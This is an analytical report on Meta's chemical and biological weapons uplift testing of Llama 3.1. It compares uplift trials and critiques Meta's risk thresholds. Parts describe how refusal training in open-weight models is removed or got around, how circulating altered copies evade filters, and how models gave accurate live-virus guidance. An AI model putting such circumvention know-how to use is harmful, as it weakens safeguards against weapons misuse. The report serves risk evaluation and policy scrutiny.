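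Another weakness of Meta's measure is that its experts had to estimate how likely each plan was to succeed. Hong and colleagues tested similar judgements by asking experts and experienced forecasters to predict the outcome of their trial. They predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks, which greatly overestimated both the novices and the models. Yet more novices than expected grew cells, a task that specialists had thought people could learn only from a mentor. Gupta and colleagues admit that their own experts' ratings are "necessarily projective rather than empirically grounded", and the same is true of Meta's.

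Laboratory trials have gaps too. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and the materials, so they didn't test whether anyone could obtain them, and their participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. The written plans in Meta's testing covered acquisition and delivery, which nobody could safely or legally test, so expert opinion about a plan may be the best evidence available for those stages.

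### How the result compares with other trials

Meta's finding was unsurprising in July 2024. Peppin and colleagues wrote later that year that every study comparing language models to internet access had found a non-significant increase in risk. Results since then have varied much more. The table lists the main trials. All except the one for Beam had a control condition without language models.

| Trial | Task and comparison | Sample | Result |
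|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 (Mouton and colleagues) | Plans for biological attacks, internet alone or with one of two models | 45 people in 15 teams | No significant difference: +0.12 and −0.56 points on a 9-point scale |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Written tasks on creating a biological threat, internet alone or with GPT-4 | 100 people: 50 with biology doctorates, 50 undergraduates | At most a mild uplift, inconclusive |
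| Meta, 2024 (Llama 3.1) | Six-hour plans for chemical or biological attacks, internet alone or with Llama | Not published | No significant uplift, no scores published |
| Anthropic, 2025 (Claude Opus 4) | Novices' work on acquiring a biological weapon | Small | Notable uplift, which contributed to stricter safeguards |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Eight weeks of laboratory work, internet alone or with several models | 153 novices | 5.2% with models and 6.6% without completed the core tasks |
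| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026 | Biology problems on a computer, internet alone or with several models | 57 novices | Odds of a correct answer 4.16 times as high (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | Plans for attacks with four types of weapon, internet alone or with an Amazon model | 527 people | Material uplift for radiological weapons only |
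| *Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026 | Five-hour written plan, Beam or Kimi K3 | 20 novices | Average scores of 0.4 (Beam) and 6.6 (Kimi K3), both medians zero |

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests with those from laboratory work. A fourfold increase in the odds of answering a question correctly is not the same kind of measurement as a 1.4-fold increase in laboratory success, and neither can be converted into points awarded for a plan.

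The early studies provide less support for Meta than their number suggests, because several small studies can all miss the same moderate effect. According to *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, a separate post of the same title on the Effective Altruism Forum, RAND's main comparison used 12 of its 15 teams. If RAND divided these equally among the internet condition and the two model conditions, each had four teams. By the formula above, four teams per condition can reliably detect only a difference of about two standard deviations or more. The post also notes, as the RAND researchers did themselves, that the results are sensitive to who happens to be on each team.

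RAND's graders judged none of the plans viable, whether or not the team had a model. This creates a floor effect. When a task is so hard that nearly everyone does badly, a tool can be somewhat useful without changing the scores much. The trial for Beam, an open-weight model from the company Reflection, had a more extreme version of this problem. Nine of the 10 participants with Beam scored zero, and so did eight of the 10 with Kimi K3. The trial can't support Reflection's conclusion that neither model "offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors", because it had no comparison group without a model and 17 of the 20 scores were zero.

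Meta didn't publish the average scores for the two conditions, so readers can't tell whether its teams also scored near the bottom of the scale. If teams in both conditions averaged 10 out of 100, the study showed mainly that six hours isn't long enough to plan a chemical or biological attack. If they averaged 50, Llama had plenty of room to improve their scores, and the lack of significant uplift would be more reassuring.

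The result from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, is the hardest to reconcile with the findings of 2024. *LLM Novice Uplift* reports that Anthropic's trials with novices showed notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons, and that this was one reason the company assigned Claude Opus 4 a stricter safety level. It also notes that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants. A small trial can miss a real effect, and tends to exaggerate the size of any effect it finds. Anthropic's result is therefore better evidence that some uplift exists than of how large it is.

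### What the result says about newer models

Meta tested two models in 2024, and its finding doesn't necessarily apply to later ones. *LLM Novice Uplift* gives the clearest warning of this. It found that by 2025, novices with language models did better than experts without them on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. On those three sets, language models had made up for a lack of expertise that might have stopped a novice in 2024.

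Open-weight models have also improved. For the Beam report, Reflection gave 13 of them 100 questions on practical laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. All 13, including Meta's Muse Glimmer, scored between 48% and 61%, while expert biologists typically scored below 31% on questions from their own specialities. A model that answers such questions well won't necessarily make its user more capable, as the laboratory trial showed, but it has more knowledge to offer than one that can't. The reason for expecting little uplift in 2024 is therefore weaker now.

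Some recent evidence is more reassuring. In the Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues tested a newer model than Llama 3.1, with a design closer to Meta's than any laboratory trial's was, and found no material uplift for chemical or biological weapons. The biological part compared 49 people who had the model from the start with 90 who didn't. By the formula used above, that is enough to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation, before any correction for multiple comparisons. If Meta's study was as large, its finding was probably sound when published. But the model in the Amazon study did provide material uplift for radiological weapons. Results depend heavily on the particular model and weapon, so a good result for one model doesn't remove the need to test the next.

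The finding may become less reliable even for Llama 3.1 itself. In *LLM Novice Uplift*, language models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, which suggests that the novices weren't getting the most out of the models. Hong and colleagues expect people to become better at this with experience, and warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. Meta's participants used Llama when few people had much practice with such systems. Anyone who downloaded the weights in 2024 can still use them, with whatever skills and software have become available since.

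## Did the tests cover what someone holding the weights could do?

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can alter the model as well as run it. Three days after Meta released Llama 3.1, the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, argued in *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024) that Meta's tests had ignored this.

The group gave Meta credit for testing voluntarily, but thought the company had run "a closed-source safety test on an open-source AI system". As far as the group could tell from Meta's paper, the company had tested only the version with refusal training, which people who hold the weights can remove. The group cited earlier research that had removed Llama 2's safeguards for $200, and it saw no evidence that Meta had checked whether Llama 3.1 could help with biological weapons once its safeguards were gone.

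### Which version did the participants use?

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta wrote that the teams had "access to Llama 3 models" with search, retrieval and code tools. Meta didn't say whether those models still had their refusal training or whether a filter checked their answers. The Center for AI Policy's objection therefore rests on an inference, and the Center was right to hedge it.

Other parts of the paper make it likely that the tested model had been trained to refuse harmful requests. The teams needed a model that could hold a conversation and use tools, and Meta taught Llama to do both in the later stage of training. That stage also included examples of safe responses alongside helpful ones. A model that could do what the teams needed would therefore have learned to refuse as well, unless Meta built a special version for the test. Meta would have had good reason to mention such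 a version, because using it would have made the finding much stronger.

Refusals may not have held the study's participants back much. If the model had declined most of what the teams asked in the preliminary study, Meta would probably have noticed and might have done something about it. Refusal training also doesn't block everything. Meta's red team, specialists who tried to get harmful answers from Llama, found several approaches that worked on successive versions of the model. But Meta recruited the study's participants for their scientific or operational experience, and they had six hours to write a plan, so there is no reason to think they were good at getting around refusals.

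### How refusals lower measured uplift

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a helpful-only model, one without refusal training, would raise the score of a team's plan by 10 points out of 100, and that its answers to ten questions contribute equally to that gain. If the refusal-trained version declines seven of the ten questions, the team gains only 3 points. With 25 teams per condition and a standard deviation of 10 points, the study would have about a 94% chance of detecting the 10-point gain but only about a 19% chance of detecting the 3-point gain.

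The loss could be even greater, because a team that spends an hour rewording refused requests has an hour less for its plan. It might even finish behind a control team that went straight to a search engine. Refusals also don't fall evenly across a project. A model may summarize a published paper but decline a question about production or weaponization, where people with no training are most likely to get stuck. The experiment would then measure Llama's help with reading and arithmetic but miss the help it could give with production and weaponization.

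A larger sample wouldn't solve this problem, because testing more teams reduces the random error in an average but doesn't correct for refusals, which lower that average. Even if Meta had published its sample size and a narrow confidence interval, the result would still describe only the version that the participants used.

Testing with refusals in place is a sensible way to measure what customers will get from a hosted model. But people who download a model can try to remove its refusals, so the same test shows only what the least determined of them will get.

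### Who can remove the safeguards?

The $200 figure is for Llama 2, and the largest Llama 3.1 model is much harder to handle. In its original numerical format, it doesn't fit in the memory of a machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors, so Meta ran it on 16 across two machines. Two people with no formal training, like those on Meta's low-skill teams, would probably struggle to retrain it.

People who want a Llama model without safeguards wouldn't necessarily have to remove the safeguards themselves, because one capable person can do the work and share the result. Transformer reported in 2024 that people could already download Llama models with the safeguards removed. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, a search for altered models on one popular hosting site now returns more than 8,000 results. The founder of Mindgard,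 a company that helps organizations defend their AI systems, told CBS News that every open-weight model has such a version. He has a commercial interest in that claim, but the search results suggest that altered copies are common. Meta had also published a version of each size of Llama 3.1 that had not been trained to refuse requests.

Once one person has paid to remove the safeguards, everyone else can download the result, so the cost of removal is a poor guide to how well the safeguards protect the public. The skill and hardware needed to run a large model remain an obstacle, but they would be one even if Llama never refused a request.

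### Licence terms and optional filters

Besides refusal training, Meta attaches an acceptable use policy to its models and offers developers a set of filters. In November 2024, Reuters reported that the Chinese military had used Llama models to develop AI tools. Meta's public policy director, Molly Montgomery, said any such use was unauthorized and violated the policy. The publication Transformer called this reply meaningless because Meta cannot stop people who already have the weights. Its reporter asked Meta how it enforces its terms, got no response, and found no public case of Meta enforcing them.

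The filters have a similar weakness. Llama Guard 3, the main one, is a separate model with 8 billion parameters that checks prompts and answers for 13 categories of harmful content. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that in Meta's tests it reduced the rate of rule-breaking answers by an average of 65%. In English, it also roughly doubled the refusal rate for harmless questions. For "indiscriminate weapons", the category closest to CBRNE, the reduction was zero, perhaps because Llama had given no such answers for the filter to catch.

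Llama Guard is useful to a company that wants to prevent misuse of a chatbot it builds on Llama, because the chatbot's users can't switch the filter off. But someone who runs Llama on their own hardware has to choose to install the filter, and a person planning an attack has no reason to. Transformer quotes Meta's researchers as expecting developers to add guardrails "as a best practice in all deployments of Llama 3", and calls this wishful thinking.

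Transformer's examples of actual misuse all involve hacking, not chemical or biological weapons. The article also accepts that people misuse hosted models and that the benefits of open weights might outweigh the harms. It makes a good case that Meta's licence and optional filters aren't reasons to think the risk was low, but it doesn't show that the risk was high.

### Meta's case for openness

According to The Digital Insider's *Meta advances open source AI with 'frontier-level' Llama 3.1*, Mark Zuckerberg argued at the launch that open source ought to be much safer because the systems are more transparent and many people can check them. In its current safety policy, Meta also argues that letting outsiders independently inspect the capabilities of open models should improve risk testing in general. Zuckerberg has also argued that a few companies shouldn't control advanced AI. Meta had commercial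 reasons for releasing its models openly, too. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) notes that Llama gave Meta influence over the wider industry, even though its rivals earned more by selling access to their models.

The argument from scrutiny has some force here because it applies to the gap that the Center for AI Policy identified. Outside researchers could repeat Meta's experiment with a version of Llama 3.1 that doesn't refuse, which they couldn't do with a hosted model unless its developer let them. But they would need dozens of participants and a panel of CBRNE experts, and they could only start after the release. When someone finds a flaw in ordinary software, users install the patch because they want to be safe, but an attacker who wants to exploit a flaw in Llama can keep the old copy.

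The defensive benefits are clearer in cybersecurity. CBS News reports that the model-hosting company Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate a break-in after hosted models wrongly blocked the work as an attack. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a joint letter that open models strengthen defence and help people find and fix vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed that open weights would make safeguards easier to develop and thought they were at least as likely to make it harder. The companies' argument is harder to apply to biological weapons, because a model that explains how to make a pathogen doesn't also supply a vaccine, whereas one that finds a software flaw can often help to repair it within hours.

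### What RAND's researchers got from Llama 3.1

Outside researchers examined Llama 3.1 but did not repeat Meta's experiment. Brent and McKelvey questioned three models from 2024 for *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025): Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reported that the models gave accurate instructions and guidance for producing a live virus, and concluded that models are "already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons".

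In the paper, Brent and McKelvey mainly dispute the idea that tacit knowledge protects the public. Tacit knowledge is skill gained through practice that is hard to put into words, such as a feel for when cells are healthy. Many safety assessments assume that a novice with good instructions will still fail without it. Brent and McKelvey studied a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and earlier efforts to document how to produce viruses. From these cases they identified what such a project needs to succeed, and argued that language models can put those things into words. Assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier, or on inadequate benchmarks, may therefore create a false sense of security.

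Their evidence can't show uplift because they had no control condition. A study by Soice and colleagues, listed in Peppin and colleagues' review of the studies available in 2024, had the same limitation. It involved 9 to 12 undergraduates and found "potential for uplift", but made no comparison with the internet.

No one tested the instructions in a laboratory either. Brent and McKelvey knew what to ask and could judge whether an answer was accurate, which a novice often can't. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with language models did no better at the core tasks than novices with the internet alone, so practical skill still seems to have been a barrier for them. The Norwegian case suggests that determined people can sometimes overcome such a barrier, but it is a single example, selected because the man succeeded. He did so years before these models existed, so his case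 doesn't show whether they help.

Meta's finding and RAND's are compatible. Meta reported that teams didn't write significantly better plans with Llama, while Brent and McKelvey reported that Llama can give correct answers about one dangerous process. But the dialogues weaken any claim that the model was harmless because it lacked the knowledge. They are also relevant to the Center for AI Policy's objection, because if Brent and McKelvey used the ordinary refusal-trained version of Llama, refusal training didn't stop it from giving this information to people who knew how to ask. In that case, Meta's teams might have obtained some real help as well.

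### The marginal-risk defence

Even if the Center for AI Policy was right that a helpful-only Llama would have improved the plans in Meta's study, Meta could still argue that the release did little harm, because an attacker could have found the same help elsewhere. Meta was assessing this kind of added risk in 2024 when it concluded that release was unlikely to "increase ecosystem risk".

The strength of the defence depends on what counts as "elsewhere". *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, summarizes a policy brief that allows analysts to compare an open model with closed models or with older technologies. Developers of open models can also compare their model with other open models. The table uses invented scores for attack plans, out of 100, to show how much the choice of comparison can matter. In each row, teams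 with the new model and no refusals average 52.

| What the comparison teams have | Their average score | Points the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 40 | 12 |
| Web search and a hosted chatbot that often refuses | 44 | 8 |
| Web search and a rival open model without refusals | 50 | 2 |

A developer could look at the first row and withhold the model, or look at the last and publish it.

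Reflection used a comparison like the last one for its open-weight model. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, it called Beam's contribution to biological weapons capability "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline". That could be true even if all the models in the baseline were dangerous. Reflection also gave Beam and other models the chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public set of multiple-choice questions that stands in for hazardous knowledge. The models scored between 58.6% and 78.2%, while random guessing would score 25%. A new model in the middle of that range adds little to what people can already download, but it is hardly ignorant of the subject. (Reflection itself warns that a high score doesn't demonstrate an ability to make weapons.)

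Meta's study used web search as its baseline, the most demanding of the three in the table. If its result holds for a model without refusals, Meta doesn't need to point to rival models. Otherwise, it has to rely on the other two baselines, and neither gives it a strong defence for July 2024.

Meta described Llama 3.1 as the "first frontier-level open source AI model", so it would have been hard to argue then that people could already download something equivalent. If that description was accurate, the only rivals that matched its largest model were hosted ones that people could not download.

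Brent and McKelvey lend some support to the comparison with hosted models, since they got similar guidance from ChatGPT and Claude. But the companies that host those models could monitor and respond to misuse. In 2026, Anthropic found that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". According to CBS News, the company banned and reported accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. If the same people had run Llama on their own machines, Meta could not have noticed.

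A test in 2024 could include only the tools available then. The weights of Llama 3.1 haven't changed since, but people can connect them to better search systems, give them newer software for carrying out long tasks, or use them alongside other models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* points out that uplift studies before a release typically assess one model at a time, so they miss what people can do with several.

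Other changes reduce the risk from an old model. Kapoor and colleagues expect marginal risk to change as models and society's defences improve. Better open models have appeared since 2024, so an attacker today would have little reason to prefer Llama 3.1. Its marginal risk in 2026 may therefore be close to zero, even though better tools have made it more capable. That doesn't justify Meta's decision to release it in July 2024, because Meta couldn't have counted on better open models appearing later.

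Meta's policies have used more than one baseline. The Frontier AI Framework of 2025 based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, a route by which someone could cause a catastrophe with the model's help. That is a strict marginal standard, because a model doesn't meet it if a rival offers the same help. Meta dropped it as the main standard in April 2026, but the replacement policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, still contains two different comparisons. When Meta decides which catastrophes the policy should cover, it asks whether people could already cause them without general-purpose AI. When it defines an uplift study, it gives the control group "existing AI models" as well as textbooks and the internet. The second comparison is less demanding than the web-only one of 2024, because the control group benefits from every model already released.

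### Meta's rules for testing open models since 2026

The 2026 policy comes much closer to addressing the Center for AI Policy's concern. Meta states that its risk assessments typically use a version of the model without safety measures. Its testers "may" retrain a model to be helpful-only so that they don't underestimate it, but Meta does not promise to do this for every model.

Meta makes a firmer commitment for models whose weights it might publish. It "will engage in domain-specific capability training", meaning it will train its own copy of the model in the dangerous subject to estimate the most that anyone else could get out of it. This should also solve much of the refusal problem, because Meta couldn't measure how well the model had learned tasks it refused to do.

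The reasoning is that if a model still performs poorly after Meta's specialists have trained it for the purpose, a small group of attackers with less money and expertise will probably fail too. Tse and colleagues had similarly advised developers to test what a well-resourced person could achieve with further training. This approach is a better test of an open model than giving volunteers the released version for six hours.

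When Meta publishes a model's weights, it also promises to test its safeguards against attackers who change the model's behaviour "through continued training", in addition to those who can only send prompts, as with a hosted model. This is a hard test to pass, given how easily people have removed refusals from earlier models. The policy requires minimum refusal rates for riskier models, but a refusal rate measured on the released version is weak evidence of how an altered copy would behave. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta gave the open-weight Muse Spark Open, released in October 2026, extra safety training because people can modify open weights. Such training may deter casual misuse, but the capability tests matter more for determined users.

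Under the new method, Meta promises only to "attempt" to find an upper bound, and the bound will be too low if its testers use poor training material or stop too early. A government with its own biologists might do better than Meta's testers. The policy also takes account of tools "in the current ecosystem", but people will still be able to use a published model with later tools.

Meta's testing also relies less on human participants now. Meta begins with quicker tests meant to detect any sign of risk. It looks more closely only if a model reaches set scores, and this closer look "may" include an uplift study. That order saves a lot of expensive work on weak models. But if the first tests miss something, Meta could publish a model's weights without ever watching people try to use the model.

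Readers should at least be able to see more of the work, because Meta promises to publish a preparedness report for each major release, detailing how it drew out the model's abilities and how much time and money it spent, though it may redact trade secrets. For the Llama 3.1 study, it disclosed the tools and the time limit, but not the sample size or whether the models could refuse requests. The 2026 rules are Meta's own, and other developers need not follow them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, found large differences between developers' safety practices and no commonly adopted standards.

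The new rules don't show how much a helpful-only Llama 3.1 would have helped the teams in 2024. The policy allows Meta to re-evaluate older models but doesn't require it to. Meta could find out how much any refusals lowered the scores by rerunning the original study with a helpful-only version.

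## When does a model cross Meta's chemical and biological thresholds?

An uplift test measures how much a model helps people, and judging the result requires a limit on how much help is acceptable. Meta hadn't published such a limit when it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 set one, using three risk levels (moderate, high and critical) and a list of the catastrophes they apply to.

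Meta rewrote the levels in April 2026, when it renamed the policy the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous". That version may no longer be current. Meta's announcement of two newer models that October, *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026), referred to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", which could be a new name or a new set of rules.

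### From a catastrophe to a test

Meta starts from an outcome it wants to prevent, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little training. Its staff and outside experts work out how someone could bring that about with a model's help, and describe part of the process as a threat scenario. In one scenario, a small group with little training becomes able to do complex laboratory work. The experts then list the enabling capabilities, which are those the model would need for the scenario to happen. In this example, these capabilities include specialist knowledge and the ability to explain technical papers to a beginner. Meta tests the model for them and, if it does well enough, tests whether people could use it to carry out the scenario.

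Meta says it works in this order because capabilities change with every generation of models, while the catastrophes worth preventing stay much the same. Capabilities also have good uses. A model that explains biochemistry clearly helps students, and Meta didn't want to rate a model as dangerous for that ability alone.

In the 2025 version, Meta used the capability tests as an "absence validation test". If a model lacked the capabilities that a scenario required, Meta could rule the scenario out and continue training. If the model had them, that was a reason to investigate further, possibly with an uplift study, but not proof that the model was dangerous.

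Meta applied similar reasoning to the scenarios. Each one described an essential part of the route to a catastrophe, so a model that couldn't get anyone through that part couldn't bring about the catastrophe. If a model could get someone through it, Meta would look for other barriers further along the route. If it found one, it would add the barrier to the framework as a new scenario, and the model could drop from critical to high. That is reasonable if the barrier is real, but Meta would be looking for it when it had a finished or nearly finished model and a strong commercial interest in finding one.

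### Which catastrophes count

Both versions cover an outcome only if it meets four criteria:

- plausible, which means that experts can trace a route to the outcome and simulate at least one scenario along it
- catastrophic, which means large-scale, devastating and possibly irreversible harm
- net new, which means that people can't already bring it about with existing tools (at that scale, at that cost, or with that level of skill)
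- instantaneous or irremediable, which means that the harm is immediate, or that nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

The first criterion keeps the policy practical, since Meta can't test for a danger it doesn't know how to simulate. It also means a danger can stay off the list because the testing methods are immature. Radiological and nuclear weapons are in this position. The 2025 version didn't cover them, and in 2026 Meta listed them as areas for further research because it says the main obstacle to nuclear weapons is getting the materials rather than the expertise. Meta doesn't make a separate argument about radiological weapons, the only type for which Gupta and colleagues found material uplift from Amazon's model.

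Chemical and biological weapons already exist, so an outcome involving them is "net new" only if it specifies something that hasn't been possible so far, such as people with little training making them. In 2025, Meta asked whether "existing tools and resources" already made an outcome possible, and those could include chatbots. If a rival's chatbot had enabled novices to make such weapons, the outcome would no longer have been net new, and Meta could have dropped it from the policy just as it became more likely. The 2026 wording solves this problem by excluding general-purpose AI from the existing tools.

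### The three outcomes

Meta numbers its chemical and biological outcomes CB 1 to CB 3. They have five threat scenarios between them.

| Outcome | Threat scenarios in 2025 | Changes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CB 1: known medium-impact chemical and biological weapons spread to people with low or moderate skill | A small group gains enough scientific and operational ability to succeed at complex chemical and biological work. A small group can consistently carry out complex laboratory procedures. | The first scenario mentions only scientific ability. In the second, a small group instead becomes able to increase the impact of an attack that would otherwise do little harm. |
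| CB 2: high-impact biological weapons, equivalent to known ones, spread to highly skilled people | A well-resourced group obtains a high-impact agent and scales up production. A well-resourced group improves a medium-impact agent until it matches a high-impact one. | The outcome now includes chemical weapons. The second scenario starts from any lower-impact agent. |
| CB 3: highly skilled people develop high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities | A group with extensive resources develops a novel agent meaningfully faster. | None |

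CB 1 covers many more people getting less powerful weapons, while CB 2 and CB 3 cover a few experts getting more powerful ones. The enabling capabilities differ for these two groups, so a model could be very useful to one but not the other. For CB 1, Meta looks for graduate-level knowledge of biology, biochemistry and chemistry, doctoral-level proficiency in the relevant speciality, and clear summaries for non-experts. Experts don't need those summaries, so for the most advanced scenarios Meta looks for specialist knowledge and skill in using biodesign tools, which are software for designing biological molecules and organisms.

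The extended CB 2 covers a skilled group making a high-impact chemical weapon, which none of the three outcomes did in 2025. Novel chemical weapons still don't fit any of them, because CB 2 is limited to the equivalents of known agents and CB 3 to biology.

The change to the second CB 1 scenario probably matters more. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Meta belongs, names Meta and Amazon as the companies whose thresholds considered whether people could carry out procedures reliably. That was a demanding standard. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, only about 5% of novices with language models completed the core tasks. The 2026 scenario doesn't require reliable execution. A model can meet it by making a crude attack more harmful, even if its users would fail at difficult laboratory work, so CB 1 has become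 easier to reach in this respect.

Meta also says that its 2026 scenarios are meant to represent the whole route to a catastrophe, rather than one essential part of it, but the table shows little sign of that. The first CB 1 scenario became narrower when Meta removed the operational side, although Meta added knowledge of operational methods to the list of enabling capabilities. The 2026 version also gives no casualty figures to separate "medium" from "high" impact, so Meta's experts must decide which outcome a given weapon falls under.

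### Moderate, high and critical

| Level | Frontier AI Framework, 2025 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate ("moderate or lower" in 2026) | The model would not provide significant uplift towards carrying out a threat scenario. | The model has relevant capabilities but could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario, however Meta might plausibly develop or deploy it. |
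| High | The model provides significant uplift towards a threat scenario but does not enable anyone to carry one out. | Deploying the model could substantially contribute to a threat scenario. |
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the deployment it proposes. | Continuing to develop the model could substantially contribute to a threat scenario. Or deploying it could uniquely enable one, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the deployment it proposes. |

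In 2025, Meta said it would release only models at the moderate level. Since 2026, it may also release models at the high and critical levels if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate.

The change from what a model "would" do in the 2025 version to what it "could" do in the 2026 version may make a large difference. An expert panel that thinks a model probably won't help, but isn't sure, can rate the model moderate under the 2025 wording but should hesitate to do so under the 2026 wording.

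The critical level now also covers harm before a model's release. For chemical and biological risks, Meta's examples are theft of the model's weights, use of the model inside the company, and the model acting on its own. The 2025 definition didn't mention any of these.

### From "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute"

According to the 2025 framework, a model uniquely enables a threat scenario if it is the "essential controlling factor" and the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". In the 2026 version, a model substantially contributes if it is "a material factor in a given outcome". Lawyers similarly distinguish between a cause without which the harm would not have happened and one that materially contributed to it.

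The table compares three invented models. The percentages are the chances that a small group of novices could carry out a threat scenario.

| Model | Chance without the model | Chance with the model | Uniquely enables? | Substantially contributes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| B | 10% | 40% | No | Yes |
| C | 10% | 11% | No | Probably not |

Model B raises novices' chance of success by 30 percentage points and model A by only 20, but only A uniquely enables the scenario, because novices had no chance without it. With numbers like these, the old wording covers only the less helpful model, while the new wording covers both.

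In its change log, Meta describes this as a new primary standard for both the high and critical levels. That overstates the change at the high level, because the 2025 table already defined "high" by significant uplift and used "uniquely enable" only for "critical". The new wording matters most for models that could do harm before release, which Meta can now rate critical even if they don't uniquely enable that harm. For harm after release, Meta kept "uniquely enable" in the definition of critical.

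The new wording may even be narrower in one way. In 2025, a model could be rated high for providing significant uplift on a task that a catastrophe requires. Suppose a model makes one difficult stage of an attack much easier, but another stage remains impossible. That model would have been rated high in 2025, but under the 2026 definition, Meta could argue that it isn't a material factor in an attack that still can't succeed, and rate it moderate.

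### Where the Llama 3 result would fall

The 2025 framework applied to Meta's forthcoming models, so Meta never had to rate Llama 3.1 under it. The obvious rating would have been moderate, since Meta had reported "no significant uplift" from Llama and the framework defines a moderate model as one that "would not provide significant uplift".

But "significant" was a statistical term in the study, while in the framework it means that the help is large enough to matter.

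In the earlier invented study with 25 teams in each condition, the results were compatible with a gain of up to 8.5 points out of 100. They would support a moderate rating if Meta's experts considered 10 points significant uplift, but wouldn't settle the rating if 5 points were enough. Meta hasn't published how many points would have counted as significant.

The study also bears directly on only one of the five scenarios, and a model is rated moderate only if it provides no significant uplift towards any of them. Its participants had low or moderate skill and planned both the science and the operations, which matches the first CB 1 scenario of 2025 so closely that Meta may have written that scenario with the study in mind. Nobody carried out laboratory procedures, so the study couldn't establish whether the model provides significant uplift towards the second CB 1 scenario. No advanced scientists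 took part, so it provided no direct evidence about CB 2 or CB 3.

Meta could have ruled out some of the others by showing that Llama 3.1 lacked an enabling capability, such as doctoral-level proficiency in the relevant field. Brent and McKelvey reported that the model gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus in their dialogues with it. This makes it harder to assume that the model lacked such a capability, though they didn't compare it with people with doctorates.

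Under the 2026 version, Meta would need even better evidence, because it now assigns a model's risk level before applying any safeguards. A study in which the model could refuse requests wouldn't be enough to establish that its risk was moderate.

### A model that isn't the only route

Model B from the table above is harder to classify. Suppose 100 small groups of novices attempt a realistic simulation of the work described in CB 1. Ten succeed with the internet alone and 40 with the model. The other 30 might also have succeeded without the model, for example by finding a trained scientist to help them.

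The model fits none of the risk levels in Meta's 2025 table if the definitions are read literally. It isn't critical, because some groups can do the work without it. It isn't moderate, because a fourfold increase in the success rate is significant uplift by any reasonable standard. It isn't high, because a high model "does not enable execution of any threat scenario", and this one does. Meta would probably have called it high, but the framework didn't require that.

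The Center for AI Policy raised part of this problem in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), three days after Meta published the framework. It credited Meta with accepting that some models may be too dangerous to release, but asked what "uniquely" meant if another model, or a small group of human experts, could provide the same help. Meta's definition answers the question about another model, but the answer is not reassuring, because if two companies had equally dangerous models, neither model would be unique.

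Some early readers of the framework doubted that high and critical would differ in practice. Suppose a biological weapons project costs $1 million without a model and $200,000 with it (invented figures). That saving sounds like uplift, but the model also uniquely enables the project for a group with only $200,000. The same argument applies to time and skill. Almost any significant uplift towards something already possible makes it newly possible for somebody, and then every high model is also critical. In the example of model B, 30 of the 100 groups succeed only because they have the model.

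Meta could reply that its scenarios specify who the attackers are, so its experts should ask whether that kind of group could already succeed, rather than imagine a new group for each budget. This is a fair answer for skill, which the CB 1 scenarios specify, but a weaker one for time and money, because the scenarios give no budget or deadline.

Under the 2026 definitions, model B clearly rates high if it is compared with the internet alone. The rating is less clear if a rival model already lets 38 of the 100 groups succeed. Meta's definition of an uplift study allows the control group to use existing AI models. Compared with a control group using that rival, model B adds only two successes, which would hardly be substantial. But a "material factor" doesn't have to be the only one available. A locksmith who opens a door for a burglar is a material factor in the burglary even if another locksmith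 nearby would have done the same. Meta's definition of "high" fits this reading better, but the policy doesn't specify which comparison decides the rating.

The boundary between high and critical is also still unclear, for a new reason. In 2026, a model is critical if it could substantially contribute to a threat scenario before release, including through theft. But someone who stole a high model's weights would get at least as much help from it as a member of the public would after release. Every high model could therefore be critical too, unless Meta judges theft too unlikely to count. Meta hasn't published how unlikely theft would have to be.

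The other route to a critical rating has a loophole, which critics pointed out in 2025 and Meta has kept. A model that uniquely enables a scenario is critical only if Meta can't mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context". If a model is too dangerous to release to the public, Meta can propose offering it only to a few trusted partners, and it may no longer be critical. Restricting access does make a dangerous model safer, but the rating then depends partly on Meta's deployment plans, so it can change without any change to the model.

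### Thresholds without numbers

In a footnote to the 2025 table, Meta wrote that the science of evaluation could not yet provide "definitive quantitative metrics for uplift". Experts would discuss the evidence instead, and senior managers would approve the verdict. In a second footnote, Meta wrote that no fixed set of scores established, at the earlier stage of testing, that a model had enough of the enabling capabilities.

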